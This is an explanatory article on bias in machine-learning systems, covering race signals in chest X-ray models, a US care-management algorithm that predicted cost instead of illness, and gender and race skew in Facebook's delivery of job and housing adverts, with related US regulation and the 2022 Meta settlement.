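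Damaging the images also failed to remove the signal:

- **Lower resolution.** AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and was still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels.
- **Noise and blur.** AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the researchers added noise to the test images, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 when they blurred them.
- **Filtering.** Networks trained on images with only the fine texture left still did well, even when radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.
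- **Cropping.** In Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, the researchers divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one of them left AUC for identifying white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave between 0.60 and 0.88.

A model can do better than chance, as in the 4 × 4 result, without being very accurate, and the noise and blur weakened the signal considerably. Still, the tests show that it is hard to remove information about race from an X-ray without ruining the image for diagnosis.

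This ability may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but predicted race less accurately and less consistently. The results suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

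### Why inferring race does not prove that a diagnosis uses it

A network trained only to predict race shows that the image contains information about race, but a diagnostic network might never extract it. To check, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease and retrained only its last layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the network's internal features contained information about race.

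Even this does not show that the information affects the diagnosis. Suppose two networks each measure the width of the heart and a texture that differs between racial groups, and calculate:

network 1: disease score = 2 × (heart width)

network 2: disease score = 2 × (heart width) + 0.5 × (texture)

A new last layer could predict race equally well from either network, but texture affects the diagnosis only in network 2. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layers of bird classifiers and found a similar difference between having a feature and using it. A medically useful feature can also reveal group membership by accident. If enlarged hearts are more common in older people, any network that measures heart width has some information about age.

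Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish new disparities in performance. Because earlier research had found racial disparities in some of the same tasks, they still conclude that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes. Their experiments did not test this, though it is a reasonable suspicion.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and other settings. For each model, they measured how well its internal features predicted age, race or sex, and how much its error rates differed between groups. They focused on errors that leave ill people untreated, such as missing a disease or wrongly reporting that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal. These error rates differed by as much as 30% between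 age groups.

Models whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that labelled X-rays as normal, 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected collapsed lungs. This supports the idea that the models used demographic shortcuts, but some other property of the models could have increased both the demographic information and the gaps.

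### Other reasons for a performance gap

Error rates can also differ between groups when a model uses no shortcut. For example, if the outcome is more common in one group, even perfectly calibrated scores can produce different error rates, as with the lender's cut-off.

Label quality can also make measured error rates differ between groups. Suppose a model finds 90% of true cases in both groups and never calls a healthy person ill. In group A, 100 people are labeled positive and all of them are ill, so the model misses 10. In group B, 100 people are labeled positive but 20 of them are healthy. The model finds 72 of the 80 who are ill and correctly calls the other 20 healthy, but those 20 count as errors. Its measured error rate is 28% in group B and 10% in group A, although it detects the disease equally well in both.

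Groups may also have different kinds of X-ray. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because its software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned possible pneumonia. Zech and colleagues could not fully separate these causes in the original data. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences in disease rates and images between most of the demographic groups they compared.

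Several tests can help to tell the explanations apart.

| Question | Test | Result in one study |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exploit a difference in disease rates? | Vary that difference in the training data and keep the overall rate the same | Larger differences raised AUC at the training hospitals but not in Indiana (Zech and colleagues) |
| Does a particular mark affect the diagnosis? | Change the mark and leave the rest of the image alone | Swapping markers changed the COVID-19 estimate (DeGrave and colleagues) |
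| Do inconsistent labels explain the gap? | Apply a stricter or more consistent definition | The drop between datasets remained (DeGrave and colleagues) |
| Does a different mix of diseases explain it? | Compare only patients with the same diagnosis | Among patients with no abnormal finding, networks could still predict race, with an AUC of about 0.95 for Black patients (Gichoya and colleagues) |

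A model's performance can also drop on new data without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution, covering overlapping but different periods. AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second. Testing a model on newer patients from its own hospital can therefore show how much performance might drop even when the hospital stays the same.

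Editing the image gives the most direct evidence that a model uses a feature, but it is hard to do for race. Researchers can swap a metal marker because they know where it is, but nobody has located the racial signal in an X-ray. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) warns that it is difficult even to define how a patient's image would look if the patient belonged to another group. Researchers can instead train the model to discard demographic information and see whether the gap shrinks.

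### Corrections that worked at one hospital but not at others

Yang and colleagues tested an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. They also tested group DRO and a form of resampling. With standard training, the rate at which the model missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Both the adversarial method and group DRO could close this gap with little change in overall AUC.

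The success of the adversarial method suggests that demographic information contributed to the gap. This evidence is not conclusive, because the method may also change other features, and group DRO closed the gap even though it is not designed to remove demographic information. The corrections also had drawbacks. Among models that predicted whether an X-ray was normal, those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration.

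The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but this was not reliably true of fairness. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

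Moving a model to a new hospital can change its error rates more for some groups than for others. A model trained at Stanford to label X-rays as normal had almost the same false-positive rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A correction made with Stanford data could not have removed this gap, because it appeared only after the move.

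Removing demographic information did reduce fairness gaps on average. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller average gaps than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. The adversarial method also had the smallest average gap of the six training methods.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* argues that removing information about group membership from a model's features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Without that information, the model has to give positive results at the same rate in every group. Suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have an enlarged heart. A model with equal positive rates must miss some older patients who have the condition or wrongly flag some younger ones who don't. Yang and colleagues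 similarly say that developers should not remove all reliance on sex when it is a direct cause of risk, as in breast cancer.

The researchers recommend regularly checking a model's performance for each group after a hospital starts using it. At the time of their study, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on developers' own assessments.

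## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The chest X-ray models had a suitable target, the presence of disease, but relied on features that caused problems. In a widely used US health-care algorithm, the problem was the target. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs accurately, but hospitals used its scores to judge who needed the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

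### How the programme selected patients

The algorithm chose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health problems extra help, including dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems try to reserve places for the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

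At the hospital in the study, the algorithm scored each patient once a year, using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received more information about them and considered whether the programme would help.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of whom had insurance. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders can rarely get for a commercial product. They also had the patients' medical records, so they could measure health separately from spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and used test results to measure the severity of diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure, high cholesterol and anaemia.

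### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

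Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients were on average at the 52nd percentile and white patients at the 50th. Black patients also made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified, but only about 12% of the sample. They were under-selected only relative to their health, since they had an average of 1.9 active conditions and white patients had 1.2.

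To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and gave the white patient's place to the Black patient if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

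The simulation behind the second figure used the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which an algorithm can only predict. It also swapped patients in one direction only, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there. For these reasons, the figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions and ranked everyone by its scores, 26.7% of the top group were Black.

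### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race.

The scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups as predictions of spending, but not as predictions of illness. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

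In a hypothetical example, two patients, A and B, each have four chronic conditions. A lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, at a cost of $12,000 a year. B works shifts, has no car and often misses appointments, so B's care costs $8,000 a year. A model predicts both costs exactly, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. It therefore accepts A and rejects B, even though they are equally ill.

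Now suppose care costs $3,000 per condition for everyone in A's group and $2,000 for everyone in B's. Patients with a predicted cost of $12,000 cost $12,000 in both groups, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost. But those from A's group have four conditions, while those from B's have six.

In the hospital's data, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Even a model that predicted these costs perfectly would have understated Black patients' needs.

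Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why spending differed, but they cite earlier research on possible causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

Cost was still an understandable choice. Insurers already record it, and Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it is a "very efficient" summary of someone's health needs. The Society of Actuaries had also evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, so its evaluation could not have revealed the problem.

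### Three targets compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

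| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models performed similarly by the usual standards. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost, for example, barely changed the share of avoidable costs in the top group, but it almost doubled the share of Black patients.

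A difference like this does not by itself prove that one target is biased. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that some outcomes are more evenly distributed across the population than others, and that some are easier to predict equally well for everyone. The case against using total cost as the target depends on separate evidence that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

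Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept each score band's enrolment rate the same but chosen patients within the band at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

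The 84% reduction in bias comes from a later experiment with the algorithm's manufacturer. The company first repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the other inputs and the training process. The excess fell to 7,758:

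(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 84%

This means patients with the same score became much more alike in health. The 84% figure does not measure how many of the patients the old score had missed got a place, or whether anyone's health improved. The design of the test also made some reduction likely, because the new target included health and the measure of bias counted chronic conditions. Comparing blood pressure or blood sugar under the new score would have been a more independent test.

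### Telling a poor target from other faults

Several other faults can make a model serve one group badly, and they need different remedies. The examples in this table are invented.

| Fault | Example in a care programme | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | The model predicts spending badly for everyone | A better model or more data |
| Missing features | The model lacks test results that would tell two patients apart | Add the test results |
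| Noisy labels | Random billing errors make some costs too high and others too low | More records, since random errors tend to cancel out |
| Selective labels | Costs are missing for patients who changed insurer | Find the missing outcomes |
| Poor target | Every bill is correct, but spending differs from illness | Predict something else |

Researchers do not always use the same names for these faults. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls the cost algorithm's fault "label choice bias" and lists it separately from measurement error and selective labels. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* calls the same case "label bias", because cost was a systematically inaccurate measure of need.

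Developers can test whether the choice of target is causing the bias by checking the model against both the target and a separate measure of the real aim. If the model predicts the target equally well for both groups, but people with the same score differ by group on the separate measure, better predictions of the same target will not close the gap.

Giving a model more information can make the problem worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel trained two models to predict cost, using artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, designed to resemble the real ones without revealing anyone's identity. The larger model used all 150 features, and the smaller used 128 features about current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected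 more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients.

Past spending partly reflects how easily someone gets care. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one has better access to specialists, past spending helps a model predict that this patient will cost more again, though it does not show that the patient is sicker.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a model predicts a proxy, and its developers measure its average squared error against the true outcome. Adding a feature changes that error by:

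(extra variation in the proxy that the feature explains) − 2 × (covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome)

The covariance is an average over groups of people who are alike on the other features. It is positive if, within these groups, the fuller model tends to give higher predictions to people with higher true outcomes. If it is zero or negative, adding a feature that changes the predictions must increase the error in predicting the true outcome, even though it improves predictions of the proxy. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra features generally help.

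Obermeyer and colleagues later advised developers to focus on the target, because an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. This advice, from their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, is quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). Removing features does not correct the target, and the cost algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. But the choice of features can still affect how many sick patients a cost model misses.

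### Was illness the right target?

A hospital might argue that cost is the right thing to predict because its programme exists partly to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) accepts that some developers have this aim, and suggests building fairness into the model's objective if they keep cost as the target. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable.

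A care-management programme may not save much money on a patient whose care is expensive. One patient may need $60,000 of dialysis that extra nursing could not prevent, while another has $15,000 of avoidable emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues say that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, although they note elsewhere that many people believe the programmes do. Avoidable cost may therefore be a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that cares only about its budget.

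Counting chronic conditions can also understate illness, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. Black patients tend to see primary-care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes, so a model that accurately predicts diagnoses would still underestimate their risk of having the disease. In the hospital's data, Black patients were sicker but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. The true gap in health may therefore have been larger than the recorded difference of 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions, and a model trained on condition counts could reproduce part of the bias it was meant to remove. Blood test results depend less on diagnosis, but they are available only for patients who have been tested.

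The sickest patient does not always benefit most from the programme. One patient might have six conditions that specialists already manage well, while another has only three, including uncontrolled diabetes that nobody is following up. Extra nursing could help the second patient more. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. Testing this assumption would require estimates of how each type of patient fares with and without the programme, ideally from a randomised trial.

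The study's main finding holds despite these objections. If the scores are meant to measure need, they understated it for Black patients, and the blood tests support this without relying on the condition counts. The objections do weaken the case for any particular replacement. None of the three targets measures benefit directly, so the study cannot show how many hospital stays or deaths a different target would have prevented.

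### What changed after the study

The paper did not name the algorithm, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum business. In October 2019 they told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, as FOX 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

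The 84% figure comes from a trial of one possible change and does not show that hospitals received a corrected product. The researchers continued to work with the manufacturer without pay and hoped to include a better target in a future version. They also offered free help to other organisations that wanted to remove bias from their algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

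The manufacturer's analysis is the strongest replication because it covered millions of new patients. It is less independent than an outside study, but the company had little reason to exaggerate the bias. Later work has focused on detecting the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three targets using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. A developer could run such a check before training a full model if someone had already thought of a better target to compare.

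### US rules in 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Organisations that use these tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination, as The Salus Group explains in *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity. HHS confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the rest of the rule remains in force.

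HHS has narrowed a separate protection under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A rule it announced on 23 July 2026 ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A score like the one in this study, which excluded race and predicted cost for an ordinary business reason, would be hard to challenge on that basis without other evidence of intent.

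Patients already could not bring such claims themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. That left enforcement to federal agencies. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the 2026 change applies only to Title VI, so it did not repeal the Section 1557 rule on decision tools.

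A rule from late 2023 also required developers of certified health-records software to disclose 31 pieces of information about how each predictive tool was built, tested and maintained, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). A clear description of the target could have alerted a hospital that its "risk" score predicted spending.

In December 2025, the office responsible for certification proposed removing these "model card" requirements, along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed 14 criteria and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

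## Facebook's delivery of job and housing adverts

An employer that advertises a job on Facebook can ask to reach all adults and still reach mostly men or mostly women. The platform chooses who in the audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will click on it. Clicks are a proxy target, as cost was for the hospital, because the employer wants suitable applicants. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) advertised 11 kinds of job to the same audience. The people shown the adverts for lumber jobs were 90% male, and those shown the adverts for supermarket cashiers were 85% female.

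### How an advert reaches its viewers

The advertiser supplies the text, picture and link, and chooses an audience, a budget and an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook then takes over. Each time a user's feed has room for an advert, the platform holds an auction among all the adverts whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

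total value = (advertiser's bid) × (estimated action rate) + (ad quality score)

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta, which owns Facebook, bids for them. The platform may also spread the spending over the advert's run (pacing), which can keep the advert out of auctions it might have won.

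In an invented example, an employer bids $2 a click to advertise a warehouse job to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each person sees one advert, and the only other bidder is a shoe shop. The adverts' quality scores are equal, so the table omits them.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate for the job advert | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Value of the job advert | 5.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Value of the shoe advert | 5 cents | 5 cents |
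| People who see the job advert | 1,000 | 0 |

A difference of 0.6 percentage points in predicted click rates produces an all-male audience. As with the lender's cut-off, the auction turns a small difference in scores into a yes-or-no decision. The employer gains very little, because if the predictions are right, 1,000 men would click 28 times, while 500 men and 500 women would click 25 times.

Men and women can also see different adverts even when their predicted interest is the same. Suppose 2.5% of each group would click, so the job advert is worth 5 cents for everyone. If the shoe shop bids more for women, making its advert worth 4 cents for men and 6 cents for women, the job advert again reaches only men. Real auctions have many competing advertisers and a separate prediction for each user, so the split is rarely this complete.

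### The effect of the budget

Lambrecht and Tucker had found an apparent case of this price effect before the 2019 study. Facebook showed their adverts about careers in science and technology to more men than women, although women were more likely to click. The researchers suspected that women cost more to reach because other advertisers were competing for them.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of budget by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. When the advert was open to all US users, the correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach mostly men without intending to, whatever the wording of its advert.

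### Swapped and invisible pictures

For their other experiments, the researchers ran the adverts they were comparing at the same time and with the same budget. They began with one advert for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. When each had only a link and a blank picture, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding audience and 40% of the cosmetics audience. Adding a headline and text made little difference. When the researchers replaced the blank pictures with real ones, the bodybuilding audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics audience more than 90% female.

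These differences appeared as soon as the adverts started running, before many people could have responded to them. In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither group's click rate changed significantly. This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures and predicting who would like them.

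To test whether Facebook classified images automatically, the researchers took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. Among all US users, the "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male and the "female" ones an audience that was about 45% male. The invisible pictures reached nearly the same mix of people as the visible versions. Users could not tell the invisible pictures apart, so their reactions could not have caused the gap. The result is strong evidence of automated image classification, though it doesn't show how the classifier works.

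### Job and housing adverts

For each of the 11 jobs, the researchers made five adverts. One showed a white man, one a white woman, one a Black man and one a Black woman, and the fifth had no people in it. All 55 adverts had the same target audience, budget and objective, which was clicks.

Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina. They built an audience of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, then inferred race from where Facebook had shown the advert. They could not infer race for the roughly 10% of the audience outside these areas.

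The audience for the lumber jobs was 72% white, while the audience for the taxi-driving jobs was 75% Black. The audience for the janitor jobs was over 75% Black and over 65% female. For housing, the estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy, with little difference by gender.

These percentages don't mean much on their own. A plain advert that linked to Google also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list had Facebook accounts or were online at the time. Ali and colleagues therefore compare adverts with one another rather than with an even split.

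The job adverts ran at the same time with the same audience and budget, so they faced the same outside competition. The differences in their delivery must have come from how the system handled their content. The text, headline, picture and link all changed with the job, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show how Facebook delivers lumber adverts in general, or whether anyone missed out on a job.

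The campaign group Global Witness later took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described these tests in an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness reported similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN article carried by KVIA, a US television station.

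### Do the differences reflect what people want?

Meta could reply that men see more lumber adverts because more men want lumber jobs, and that accurate predictions save employers money and spare users adverts that don't interest them. Ali and colleagues accept that differences in interest may explain their results for music. An advert for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, compared with 13% for hip-hop albums and 45% for a general list of albums.

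Interest cannot explain all of the results, though. Women were more likely than men to click on the science and technology adverts but saw them less often. The software was also predicting reactions to the pictures that were invisible to people, but that situation was artificial, and it might predict reactions to ordinary pictures well.

The best way to separate interest from prediction error would be to show an advert to a random sample of its audience and compare actual clicks with predicted ones. Suppose Meta predicts click rates of 2.8% for men and 2.2% for women, and shows the advert to 10,000 randomly chosen people from each group. If men click 280 times and women 220 times, the predictions were right. If each group clicks 250 times, the whole predicted gap was an error. A normal campaign is much less informative, because the women who see the advert are often those the system rated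 most likely to click. Outside researchers would need Meta's help to run this test, because they can't see its predictions.

Even accurate predictions of who will click on a job advert are a poor guide to who could do the job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, a 2021 audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, took qualifications into account by pairing similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women. For example, Domino's delivery drivers were mostly men, while Instacart's were more often women. People qualified for one of these jobs are generally qualified for the other, but Facebook's delivery still followed the gender mix of each company's existing workforce. The researchers found no such pattern on LinkedIn.

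The audit makes it unlikely that differences in qualifications explain Facebook's results, but differences in interest still could, since more women may want to work for Instacart. The LinkedIn result suggests that a large platform can deliver job adverts without this pattern. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the paired-advert method to racial differences in the delivery of college adverts.

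A prediction that is correct about women on average can still be wrong about a woman who wants to work in a lumber yard. She could read the job pages of a newspaper aimed at men, but on Facebook she can't easily find out which adverts she isn't seeing.

### Disparate impact and indirect discrimination

In the United States, a disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. It usually has three steps:

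1. The claimant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with a smaller disparity.

The European equivalent is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Showing a job advert to the people most likely to click on it is an apparently neutral practice.

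Under either rule, proof that men click more often might help Meta justify its system, but a court could still ask whether another delivery method would serve advertisers about as well.

### The 2022 housing settlement

In the first legal settlements, in 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues warned that limits on targeting could make delivery matter more, since a broader audience gives the platform more people to choose from. Sapiezynski and colleagues later tested Special Ad Audiences, a Facebook tool for finding new users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and found that demographic bias persisted despite the settlements.

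The US government sued Meta over delivery on 21 June 2022. It alleged that the algorithms that choose who sees housing adverts relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Six days later a court approved a settlement, the terms of which appear on the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also had to build a "variance reduction system" (VRS), which works as follows:

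1. Meta calculates each group's share of all the adverts that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. This is the eligible ratio.
2. Once the housing advert is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the views of that advert. This is the delivery ratio.
3. For each group, the system takes the difference between the two ratios, ignoring plus and minus signs. It adds these differences and halves the total to get the variance.
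4. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce the variance, and measures again.

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10, or 10%. Moving a tenth of all views from women to men would bring it to zero.

Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive anyone's race or gender, only the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. But Baumann points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those characteristics directly.

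Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance of no more than 10% for gender, and 81% for estimated race. Imana and colleagues found three weaknesses in these terms:

- **Views instead of people.** An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance if the eligible ratio were equal.
- **Exempting the largest adverts.** Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the biggest 19% of adverts. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the biggest 19% had 78.9% of the views. The researchers describe this as a possibility and do not claim that Meta did it.
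- **Levelling down.** Meta could close a gap by showing the advert to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

### Did the variance reduction system work?

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Meta applies the VRS to any advert labelled as housing, so the researchers gave one advert in each pair that label and ran the other without the VRS.

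In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that used the system. This estimate may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. Still, adverts for very different products reached audiences with a similar racial mix, which is good evidence that the system changed who saw them.

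With the system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests of the hair-product advert, both groups being compared saw it less often, which is known as levelling down.

The researchers also tested a simpler method, dividing the same $20 budget equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves because the settlement bans targeting by protected characteristics, so Meta would have to do it for them. The result suggests that the VRS lost reach because of how Meta designed it, not because balancing an audience necessarily reduces reach.

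Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. The hair-product advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the advert was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, so the voluntary version had a much weaker effect. This comparison used only one advert and three audiences, but it is the only one of these tests that is directly relevant to how Meta treats job adverts.

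Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta paid and the government approved, checked compliance every four months using figures from Meta. It didn't run test adverts or receive any information about costs. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

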